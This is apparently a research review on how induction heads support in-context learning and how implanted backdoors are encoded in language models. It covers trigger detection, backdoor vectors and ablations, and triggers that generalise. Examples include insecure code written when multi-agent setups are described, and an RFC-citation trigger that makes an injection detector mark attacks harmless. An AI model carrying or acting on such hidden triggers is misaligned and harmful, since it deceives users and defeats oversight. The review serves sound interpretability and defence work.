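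In all three models (ordinary, grown and looped), ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, but reduced the token-loss difference less. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, so duplication had spread an early copying mechanism through the network.

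The effect of removing heads also depended on position in the text. With 9 per cent of heads removed, the damage from losing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but function vector heads remained more important in the ordinary model.

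### Can few-shot ability develop without strong copying?

A model might need induction heads during training even if it no longer needs them afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in Pythia models around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Induction might help the model learn the later mechanism, or these heads might do both jobs, with induction becoming less visible as the other develops. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because function vector heads with low induction scores are also important for few-shot tasks. The order in which the heads appear doesn't show whether the model needs induction heads first.

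Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing which tokens the model is trained to predict. Their method, HAPAX, excludes a token from the loss if it has already followed the same previous token in that text. In "A B C A B D", only the second B is excluded, though the model still reads it as context.

HAPAX's rule removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against exact induction. Wherever a prediction still counts, the right token has never followed the current token earlier in that text, so exact induction can only give a wrong answer. At the second B in the example, an induction head would promote C, but the right answer is D.

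Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with about 1 billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, they left 31.7 per cent of the tokens out of the loss. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. They also trained a control model, leaving out the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for HAPAX. Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore doesn't explain why the HAPAX model was worse at copying.

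The HAPAX model also had fewer induction heads. In repeated random text, only one of its heads gave more than 80 per cent of its attention to the right position, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Among the ten heads in each model that attended most to that position, six in the HAPAX model and two in the ordinary model lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 few-shot tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of finding it in the input, with five examples per prompt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. A second version of the test excluded examples that had the right answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

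| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the standard test, HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a significant difference. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28. Both models also developed the ability to do these tasks at about the same time. When the model had to pick its answer out of the input, HAPAX did worse on all but one of the tasks that showed a significant difference.

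The advantage on the second version probably overstates what HAPAX gained, because repeating an earlier answer is always wrong in that version and HAPAX discourages repetition. This is clearest on the sentence-level tasks, where excluding the answer from the examples nearly doubled the HAPAX model's accuracy, presumably because the model had been avoiding correct answers it had already seen.

These results show that a model of this size can develop few-shot abilities of this kind without first going through the usual sudden growth of strong copying heads. They also weaken the timing argument from 2022. The token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model but got worse during HAPAX training. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that exact induction can't predict, the jump disappeared in the ordinary model, and the two models didn't differ significantly. The jump therefore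 appears to reflect mainly the model learning to copy.

About a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy remained under HAPAX, and some heads still attended to the right positions, so it doesn't show that few-shot learning can do without induction altogether. HAPAX could also leave circuits that match by meaning. A stricter version ignored the loss on near-repeats as well, using the similarity of token embeddings to identify them. It reduced copying accuracy by 89 per cent, yet when the answer was excluded, it still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. But later layers can represent two phrases as similar even if their token embeddings are not, so the model could still learn to match such phrases.

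Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 billion weights and from tasks on which even the ordinary model often fails. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion weights and in two more runs of the smaller model. Function vector heads still developed under HAPAX and remained important for the tasks. But an ordinary model may use its copying heads to develop abilities that a HAPAX model develops another way.

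### When simple copying explains more than expected

Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's internal vectors can come to mirror a map described only in the prompt. They placed 16 words on a four-by-four grid and gave language models a long random walk across it, in which each word neighboured the one before. The models gradually learned to predict valid next words. When the researchers averaged the vectors for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the points formed a grid. They concluded that the models could do the task because they had reorganised their representations to fit the grid.

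In 2026, the blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offered a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid step. The grid has only 48 ordered pairs of neighbours, and a walk of 1,400 words contains each pair about 29 times on average. The post tested this by ablating heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024.

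| Heads ablated | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give about 0.20, so removing either type of head eliminates most of the ability. The grid disappeared from the plots when 32 previous-token heads were removed but remained when 32 induction heads were removed, so a model can represent the grid and still do the task badly.

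Previous-token heads could produce the map as a side effect, because the preceding word that they record is always a neighbour in this task. Averaged over many positions, the vector for word $i$ becomes roughly

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

where $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Words that are close on the grid share parts of this sum, so their vectors become more similar. In a toy model, applying the formula once to 16 random vectors was enough to produce the grid. The formula leaves out the way real heads transform what they copy. It also doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only late in the walk, although previous-token heads are active from the start.

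Induction works well for grid tracing because any word that followed the current word earlier is still a valid answer. When a hidden context determines which token follows which, a model also has to work out which earlier pairs apply. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that induction heads rely on separate context-matching heads for this. Removing those heads sharply reduced the model's accuracy and made the induction heads worse at finding the right positions. Removing the same number of other heads reduced accuracy much less.

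## How an implanted backdoor is encoded inside a model

When a trigger appears, a backdoored model has to recognise it and change its behaviour. In a direct encoding, a single stored link from trigger to response does both. In a factored encoding, a detector recognises the trigger and writes a signal to the residual stream, and a separate circuit turns that signal into behaviour. That circuit may already exist because the model uses it for something else.

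The two encodings can produce exactly the same outputs. Let $t$ be the vector that represents the trigger, $s$ a signal vector of length 1, and $u_1,\dots,u_k$ the unembedding vectors of the tokens that the backdoor promotes. As sums of stored associations, the two encodings are

$$W_{\text{direct}}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j t^\top,\qquad W_{\text{detect}}=s\,t^\top,\quad W_{\text{read}}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j s^\top$$

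Because $W_{\text{read}}W_{\text{detect}}$ equals $W_{\text{direct}}$, with a single trigger researchers can't tell from the outputs alone which encoding a model uses. They have to intervene inside the model, for example by disabling the suspected reading circuit and checking whether ordinary behaviour also gets worse.

With $m$ triggers that all promote the same $k$ tokens, a direct encoding needs $m\times k$ associations. A factored encoding needs $m+k$, or only $m$ new ones if the reading circuit already exists. For one trigger and a one-token response, the direct encoding uses fewer associations, one instead of two. For one trigger that promotes 10,000 French tokens, the direct encoding needs 10,000 associations, while the factored encoding adds only one if the model already writes French. A fixed boost to every French token also wouldn't produce sensible text, because the right word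 depends on the prompt.

### What the copying results suggest

None of the copying experiments involved a backdoor, so applying their results here is an inference. When Song and colleagues trained a small model on repeated patterns drawn from a small pool, it memorised the patterns instead of learning to copy. A backdoor with one fixed trigger and one fixed response resembles a pool with a single pattern. Once the model has stored that link, learning a more general rule would do little to reduce its training error further.

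Training on many varied trigger-response pairs should push a model more strongly towards learning a rule instead of memorizing each pair. Suppose each trigger has its own response, and the two are always related in the same way, for example by translation. A table of pairs grows with every new trigger while the rule stays the same size, as in the counting argument for copying. Varying only the responses should have a narrower effect. If one fixed trigger precedes thousands of different French texts, training encourages the model to reuse its knowledge of French, but not to respond to any other trigger.

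This inference is weaker for large models. Song and colleagues trained their models from random weights, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) starts with one that can already copy, translate and refuse requests. Such a model might learn a general rule from only a few examples.

### A possible link to induction heads

There is hardly any direct evidence that induction or copying heads take part in backdoors. The closest is a remark in an appendix to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), which studies Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers included two harmless triggers in the training text, each three Latin words long. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

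In the 1B model, information about the German trigger first appeared at a token inside the trigger and moved to the trigger's last token around layer 12. Lasnier and colleagues call this pattern suggestive of an induction head but did not test for one. They did not see the pattern for the French trigger or in the larger models. Many heads move information between positions without performing induction. Researchers could test for induction by identifying the head responsible and checking whether, in a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

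### Trigger heads and ordinary language heads

Lasnier and colleagues mainly asked whether the triggers use the same heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they took each head's average output on prompts with a real trigger, patched it into prompts with one of ten fake Latin triggers of the same length, and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. To find the language heads, they used prompts without triggers and patched from French or German prompts into English ones.

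They then compared the ten strongest heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists. If the two lists share $x$ heads, the index is

$$J=\frac{x}{20-x}$$

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German. Random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. Many of the language heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, so the model evidently uses them for language in general.

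In each model, the head that overlapped most also produced similar average outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where the similarity was 0.13.

This is good evidence of shared parts on the output side, but not of how the model recognises the trigger, because the method selects heads that make French or German more likely. In the 8B model, three heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32 (numbered from 0). Information about the trigger gathers at its last token much earlier, within the first eighth of the layers.

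Ablating the shared heads made German text harder to predict both with and without the trigger, as expected if the trigger relies on ordinary language heads. But it barely affected French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other ways to produce French because they were trained on so much of it.

### Following the French trigger through the 8B model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger in the 8B model from input to output. The trigger has three words of three tokens each. Immediately after it, they measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. They scored each patch by the share of this difference it restored.

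| Layers | What the last trigger position contains | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | A growing record of all nine trigger tokens | Restoring this position alone becomes increasingly effective |
| 8–30 | A signal that leads to French but that language classifiers mostly miss | Corrupting the position removes the French response |
| 31 | A preference for French tokens | The feed-forward block restores about 62 per cent of the effect |

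In the early layers, many heads together gather the tokens. No single head restored more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25 per cent. When the nine tokens were shuffled, no head in layers 3 to 6 had a noticeable effect.

The order of whole words matters much less than the order of tokens within them. The original trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time. Completely reversing the word order lowered the rate to 69.8 per cent. When all nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger.

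Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the words together. A sum doesn't depend on order, so this would explain why most word orders work, but not why the reversed order works less well. The result resembles the blurred record of recent tokens that helps some induction heads match longer passages, but this is only an analogy because the researchers did not test whether the same heads do both.

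Kulumba and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French in every layer but labelled triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26. The trigger's signal still caused the model to produce French, so the researchers conclude that it travels in directions perpendicular to the ordinary difference between French and English.

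The evidence that the signal is perpendicular to the French direction is weaker than the probe result. The researchers estimated the French direction by subtracting the vectors of 30 English sentences from those of their French translations. The 30 differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seemed most hidden, there was no stable French direction to compare it with. The experiment shows that these probes miss the signal, but not exactly how the signal differs from ordinary French.

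Corrupting the last trigger position at any layer removed the French response. At the final layer, this corruption would remove almost any response, because the model computes its next prediction from that position. The results for the other eight trigger positions are more informative. Corrupting them at layer 28 or later had almost no effect, so by then the model no longer needs them for its next prediction.

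It's less clear when the gathering ends. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22 per cent of the effect on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens also mattered most in layers 0 and 17, so the last position may read from the trigger again halfway through the model. Lasnier and colleagues separately found a head in layer 17 that responds to both triggers. Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what layer 17 does.

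The layer at which the gathering starts is also uncertain, because the estimate depends on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1 per cent of the effect when they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, but 47 per cent when they used common English words. The noise often made the model write nonsense, so the English words are probably the better baseline. The two methods' results differed by no more than about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31.

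### Detecting the trigger and controlling the response

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, broke the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector $x$ from a small number of features:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They then tested whether setting the strongest candidates to zero stopped the language switch, and whether adding one of these features to a prompt without a trigger caused the switch.

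The table shows results for layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on data that included extra examples of the triggers. "Switches caused" is the percentage of untriggered prompts that changed language. "Switches prevented" is the fall in the percentage of triggered prompts that changed language. Each figure is the best of several runs.

| Source of the features | French switches caused | French switches prevented | German switches caused | German switches prevented |
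|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feed-forward output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Residual stream | 89 | 79 | 0 | 92 |

All three sources contained features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only those from the residual stream gave much control over the response. Earlier layers may have already written the signal into the residual stream. The attention and feed-forward outputs in layer 15 contain only what that layer adds, so changing them would leave the earlier signal in place.

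These features made it easy to prevent German output but not to cause it. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1 per cent of the training text, but that can't fully explain the difference, because a feature at the same layer, from an autoencoder trained without any trigger text, switched the output to German on 93 per cent of prompts. Adding a single direction can therefore make the model start writing German, but the features that best identify the trigger don't supply that direction.

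In the run that gave the strongest French result, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. A signal shared by both triggers can't determine the language alone, so something else must specify French or German. This would fit a factored encoding well. But the autoencoder in that run used only about one feature per token, so it may have merged two signals that the model keeps separate.

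In a broader comparison, Antoun and colleagues also found that the two triggers shared features in the larger model. Of the layers where a comparison was possible, 13 of 27 in the 8B model had features that detected both triggers well, compared with none of 10 in the 1B model. In the residual stream after the last layer of the 8B model, the features mostly reflected that the switch to French had already happened. Removing them didn't prevent the switch, and adding them hardly ever caused it.

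### Where the Gaperon studies agree and differ

All three studies support the view that the model detects the trigger early, holds a signal at the trigger's last token, and produces the new language late. But the same five researchers wrote all three and studied the same models, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The studies differ over which late components produce the language. Lasnier and colleagues patched individual attention heads and found large effects in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues also patched feed-forward blocks, and the last block had by far the largest effect. The French ablations suggest that the heads may help without being essential. The studies also used different replacement inputs and measured different tokens, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

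The papers also seem to disagree about the middle layers. Lasnier and colleagues say the trigger hijacks ordinary language components, while Kulumba and colleagues say its signal bypasses the ordinary representation of language. Both can be right if the signal stays separate through most of the model and joins the language circuits near the end. However, Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary French depends on the last feed-forward block. The German ablations are better evidence of shared circuits because they damaged both triggered and ordinary German.

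The evidence favours a factored encoding, in which a detector requires the right tokens within each word and the output side partly reuses existing language circuits. This matches what the copying results would predict for one fixed trigger and many different continuations. But testing with language switching is biased towards this result, because the task almost forces a model to reuse circuits it already has. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence could work quite differently.

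### Early feed-forward blocks

The first detailed study of such mechanisms, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), found instead that early feed-forward blocks and the trigger's embedding mattered most. It began with three-layer models trained on lists of positive and negative words, in which one positive word served as the trigger and made the next words negative. Mean-ablating any of the three feed-forward blocks removed the trigger's effect. Attention mattered too, but the backdoor could still form when training left the attention heads unchanged.

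They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. The backdoor succeeded only 29 per cent of the time. Ablating the feed-forward block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 (numbered from 1) lowered the success rate to between 13 and 19 per cent. Ablating attention in any layer from 2 to 8 left it between 23 and 29 per cent. Ablating either the attention or the feed-forward block in layer 1 made the model incoherent, so those results are hard to interpret.

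A backdoor can also form outside the early blocks. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single feed-forward block during fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell to between 12 and 14 per cent, whether the block was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. This suggests that training doesn't have to build the backdoor in one particular place. However, freezing a block changes what the rest of the model learns, so the experiment can't show where a backdoor would form if no block were frozen.

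### A few heads and a "backdoor vector"

Later work on larger fine-tuned models traced backdoors to attention heads. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three kinds of backdoor. One made the model mislabel news articles, another made it refuse every request, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers ranged from a single word to a sentence.

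To rank the heads, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over triggered prompts and inserted the average into clean ones. Ablating about 3 per cent of all heads, chosen by this ranking, reduced the attack success rate by about 90 per cent. They then used the selected heads to build a backdoor vector. *SafeSeek* (2026), a later study of safety-related circuits, describes its use as adding a multiple of the vector to the model's internal state:

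$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the residual vector at one position in one layer and $v$ is the backdoor vector. A positive $\lambda$ strengthens the backdoor and a negative one suppresses it. Changing $h$ alone could raise the success rate to nearly 100 per cent on clean prompts or lower it to nearly 0 on triggered ones.

The backdoor vector could be the signal in a factored encoding, but this test doesn't rule out a direct encoding. If the heads write the response directly into the logits, inserting their combined output will also produce that response. To establish that the encoding is factored, researchers would have to show that later layers transform the vector, or that other triggers produce the same signal.

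Yu and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. The probes were 90 to 100 per cent accurate from layer 1 onwards. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and after layer 17 probes generally worked across layers. This suggests that the representation changes in the first half of the model and then settles. But a model without a backdoor would probably also represent whether a prompt contains an unusual phrase, so high accuracy alone isn't evidence that a probe has found the backdoor.

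The success rate can also miss backdoor behaviour that remains after an intervention. The blog post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduced the ablation and vector results on the same two models, but objects that the measure counts only one exact response. A model that changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" counts as cured even though it still refuses. The selected heads clearly affect the backdoor's output, but a 90 per cent fall in the success rate doesn't establish that they contain 90 per cent of the mechanism.

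*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found large effects from individual heads. Making one head in a critical layer attend equally to all available positions lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 60 per cent, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon, by contrast, no early head restored more than about 3 per cent of the effect. These results don't necessarily conflict. If a detector needs ten heads to work together, disrupting one can do a lot of damage even though restoring one achieves little. Each prompt is also scored as either a success or a failure, so a modest change in the logits can greatly lower the success rate.

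### A theory of attention to the trigger

Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, proved that even a single attention head can learn a backdoor. Their idealised model sorts inputs into two classes. Each input $X$ contains $T$ token vectors. Some point towards the correct class, and the rest are noise. In poisoned examples, trigger vectors replace some of the noise and the label is wrong. The model computes

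$$f(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_i\,\nu^\top x_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention given to token vector $x_i$, and $\nu$ turns each vector into a vote for one of the classes. The sign of $f(X)$ is the prediction. If an informative token votes +1 and a trigger votes −4, the trigger wins whenever it gets more than a quarter as much attention as the informative token.

Gradient descent can produce a model that is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always wrong on triggered ones, but only if the trigger is strong enough to affect the prediction and poisoned examples do not dominate the training data. In simulations with artificial data, a successful backdoor left clean accuracy at 100 per cent and made every triggered prediction wrong. A weaker trigger had no effect. When poisoned examples were too common, clean accuracy fell to 69 per cent.

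The theory describes a direct encoding, because the trigger's own vector both attracts attention and pushes the output toward the wrong class. The model in the theory has no later layers that could use an intermediate signal. The theory therefore shows that a backdoor doesn't need a factored encoding, but it doesn't show which encoding a full language model will learn.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in backdoored models, but not in clean ones, the 1 per cent of heads with the most concentrated attention attended much more to trigger tokens than to other tokens. This supports the idea that some heads select the trigger, but it doesn't show what those heads output or whether the backdoor depends on them.

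### Why the studies point to different components

The studies differ in trigger, task and training method, and they didn't all examine the same components.

| Study | Trigger | Response | How the model acquired it | Most important components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel, small models | One word | Negative words | Training on artificial word lists | Feed-forward blocks and embeddings |
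| Lamparth and Reuel, GPT-2 Medium | Three words | Toxic text | Fine-tuning | Early feed-forward blocks |
| Yu and colleagues | A word, phrase or sentence | Wrong label, refusal or harmful answer | Fine-tuning with LoRA | About 3 per cent of attention heads |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Nine tokens | French text | Original training | Many early heads and the last feed-forward block |
| Wang and Arora | Artificial token vectors | Wrong label | Idealised gradient descent | One attention head, the only one in the model |

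Trigger length probably explains part of the difference. A feed-forward block can detect a one-token trigger from that token's vector alone, but it can detect a nine-token phrase only after attention has brought the tokens' information to one position. Length can't explain all of the difference, since the early feed-forward blocks mattered most in GPT-2 Medium even though its trigger had three words. Attention may have already combined the information from those words before the blocks detected the phrase.

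How a backdoor works after the model recognises the trigger depends on the output it must produce. A wrong label or a fixed refusal requires only a small, predictable change, so a few heads might produce it directly. Continuing in French requires different words for each prompt, which favours a signal that existing circuits can use. Toxic text also varies from prompt to prompt, but Lamparth and Reuel did not test whether their backdoor reused a circuit for ordinary toxic language.

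The training method affects where a backdoor can form. LoRA, which Yu and colleagues used, freezes the original weights and learns small additions to selected matrices. Users often apply LoRA only to attention matrices, in which case the changes that create the backdoor can't be in the feed-forward blocks. Gaperon's triggers were part of its original training, so every component could adapt to them while the model was still learning French and German.

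The methods of analysis also matter. Yu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so their result can't establish that heads matter more than feed-forward blocks. Lamparth and Reuel ablated whole attention layers at once, so they couldn't tell whether a few heads accounted for most of the effect. These explanations remain inferences because none of the studies changed one factor at a time. A direct comparison would involve planting a backdoor in copies of one model, varying only the trigger's length, the response or the training method, and measuring heads and feed-forward blocks the same way.

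## When a backdoor responds to triggers absent from training

A model trained on a single trigger may also respond to other inputs that share some property with it. If the training data contain many triggers that follow a pattern, the model may learn the pattern and respond to new triggers that fit it, much as a copying circuit handles pairs of tokens that never occurred together.

### Held-out presidents

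In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a family of triggers. Each trigger was a random string with a number $n$ at a fixed position, and it made the model act like the $n$th US president. They left some presidents out of the training data and then tested the triggers for those presidents.

With some random seeds, accuracy on the held-out presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, while with others it stayed near chance. Chance was 0.83, so a model that had learned nothing about the held-out triggers would still get about five out of six items right. Perfect accuracy is therefore good evidence of generalisation, but a score of 0.9 would have been weak evidence.

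The training loss fell smoothly in both groups, with no sign of the jump. This makes sense if two solutions fit the training data equally well. A model can store each trained trigger with its president, or it can read the number and use the order of presidents it has already learned. Only the second works for held-out presidents. Similarly, some of Li and Webb's small models answered correctly long before they began to rely on roles.

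### A year that reverses the trained goals

In their other main test of backdoors, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in *Terminator 2* and later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model could adopt the malevolent goals of the character in the first film, which is set in that year. The training data contained neither this trigger nor the malevolent behaviour.

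A reader of the post by Betley and colleagues pointed out that the training goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognise the character. Betley and colleagues agreed, but replied that the data also supported the opposite prediction, because in a later film the character says he has been protecting Sarah Connor since 1973, a period that includes 1984. They say the model chose the villain only some of the time.

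Their explanation for a related experiment helps here. After training on outdated bird names, GPT-4.1 acted in other ways as if it were the 19th century. Betley and colleagues compare this with Bayes' rule, in which the probability of an explanation $h$ after seeing data $D$ is

$$P(h\mid D)\propto P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Two possible explanations of the Terminator training examples are "always protect people" and "act like the character in the film set in that year". If both fit the examples equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior $P(h)$, which may be higher for the second in a model trained on a lot of text about the films. Betley and colleagues offer this kind of account only after the fact and say they have no general theory that predicts how a model will generalise.

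They repeated selected experiments on open models, so the effects aren't unique to GPT-4.1. They call both results inductive backdoors because the model learns the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples, but the name isn't evidence that induction heads are involved.

### How the training triggers affect the range

Training on more varied triggers seems to help a model learn a broader rule. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write insecure code when the prompt implied that it was working with other AI agents, and secure code when it was working alone. They trained one version on three ways of describing a group of agents and another on nine, then tested both on five other kinds of description, using coding tasks that were also absent from training.

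| Situation described in the prompt | Insecure code (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One agent, with or without human review | 0 |
| One agent, with vocabulary about multiple agents | 0 |
| Several agents, with human review | 97 |
| Several agents, new descriptions, after training on nine kinds | 98 |
| Several agents, new descriptions, after training on three kinds | 19 |

The vocabulary control makes simple keyword matching unlikely, and the review conditions show that the model wasn't just responding to a lack of oversight. A model trained with a second seed and a related Qwen model both reached 100 per cent on the new descriptions. All the evidence comes from descriptions in prompts, so we don't know whether the model would respond the same way inside a real group of agents.

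The gap between 19 and 98 per cent resembles the pool-size threshold that Song and colleagues found for copying. But the version with nine kinds of description also had more training examples, so Wang and Mannby can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Training both versions on the same number of examples would isolate the effect of variety.

A backdoor trained on one fixed trigger can also respond to others that its author didn't intend. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small Qwen model to detect prompts that try to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the model label such prompts as harmless after a citation of one particular RFC, a type of numbered document that includes internet standards. With enough poisoned data, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96 per cent of the time, but similarly structured citations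 of other technical standards did so only 17 per cent of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the exact phrase or to technical citations in general.

The exact phrase had a larger advantage over other RFC citations when there was less poisoned data. In one such model, the original trigger worked 53 per cent of the time and the other citations 26 per cent. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises something close to the whole phrase and later responds to the single token.

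The trigger alone isn't enough to predict which of its tokens a model will respond to. A small Llama model trained on the same phrase responded to its first word, "per", and the backdoor also worked with unrelated phrases that began with that word. With another trigger, the Qwen model learned to respond to a combination of several tokens. That backdoor still worked after some changes of wording, but it didn't carry over to any other category tested. The Latin trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied also depended on several tokens.

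A model can acquire triggers that nobody planted. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the models almost always behaved well on general questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31 per cent, averaged over three training seeds.

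A trigger's form can matter more than its meaning. Researchers trained some of the study's models with an instruction that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable, to stop it from spreading. Afterwards, instructions of similar form could trigger misalignment even if they meant the opposite. A model that responds to a new trigger may therefore have learned a much cruder rule than the researchers intended.

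The range also depends on how much the trigger's context differs from the model's normal context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment that first trained a model to respond under a special prefix as it normally would, then trained a new behaviour under that prefix. In all nine conditions, the first step made the behaviour less confined to the prefix. In one condition, the measure of confinement for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A high success rate on new triggers is therefore evidence of a learned rule only if the behaviour stays rare on similar inputs that don't fit the rule.

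### What would implicate induction heads

If a president's trigger appears once and the prompt contains no earlier example of the response, an induction head has nothing to match. Other attention heads may still carry the number from the trigger to later positions.

To show that induction heads take part, researchers would first have to identify them using repeated random tokens. Ablating these heads should then stop the held-out triggers from working, but leave the model able to imitate the same presidents when asked by name. Ablating the same number of other heads should affect the triggers much less.

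Patching could test whether the heads carry the president's number. If they do, inserting their outputs from a prompt with the trigger for Lincoln, the 16th president, into a prompt with the trigger for Grant, the 18th, should make the model act like Lincoln. Researchers could also compare these heads with the ones active when a prompt asks for Lincoln directly, to find out whether the backdoor uses the ordinary circuits for imitating presidents. Lasnier and colleagues made this kind of comparison between triggered and ordinary French.

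The failed training runs would be a useful control, because they fit the training triggers but didn't learn the rule. A component that implements the rule should affect the model's response to held-out triggers in a successful run and have no counterpart in a failed one. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's weights, so researchers would need an open model that generalises in the same way.

Lelle patched a backdoor that responded to new triggers. He replaced activations in the poisoned Qwen model, four layers at a time, with activations from a version trained without poisoned data. On 30 inputs with the original trigger, the backdoor worked 73 per cent of the time before patching. Replacing the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3 per cent. Replacing the attention heads' value vectors never reduced it below 47 per cent.

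Lelle concludes that the feed-forward blocks carry the response and that the attention values play no part. The second conclusion is less well supported, because the backdoor's success rate fell from 73 to 47 per cent, a loss of eight of the 30 inputs. Both versions share the original model's attention heads, so the experiment tests only what the poisoned data changed and can't rule out that the backdoor relies on copying heads that already existed. Lelle also didn't patch the queries and keys.

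### Different inputs that reach the same internal region

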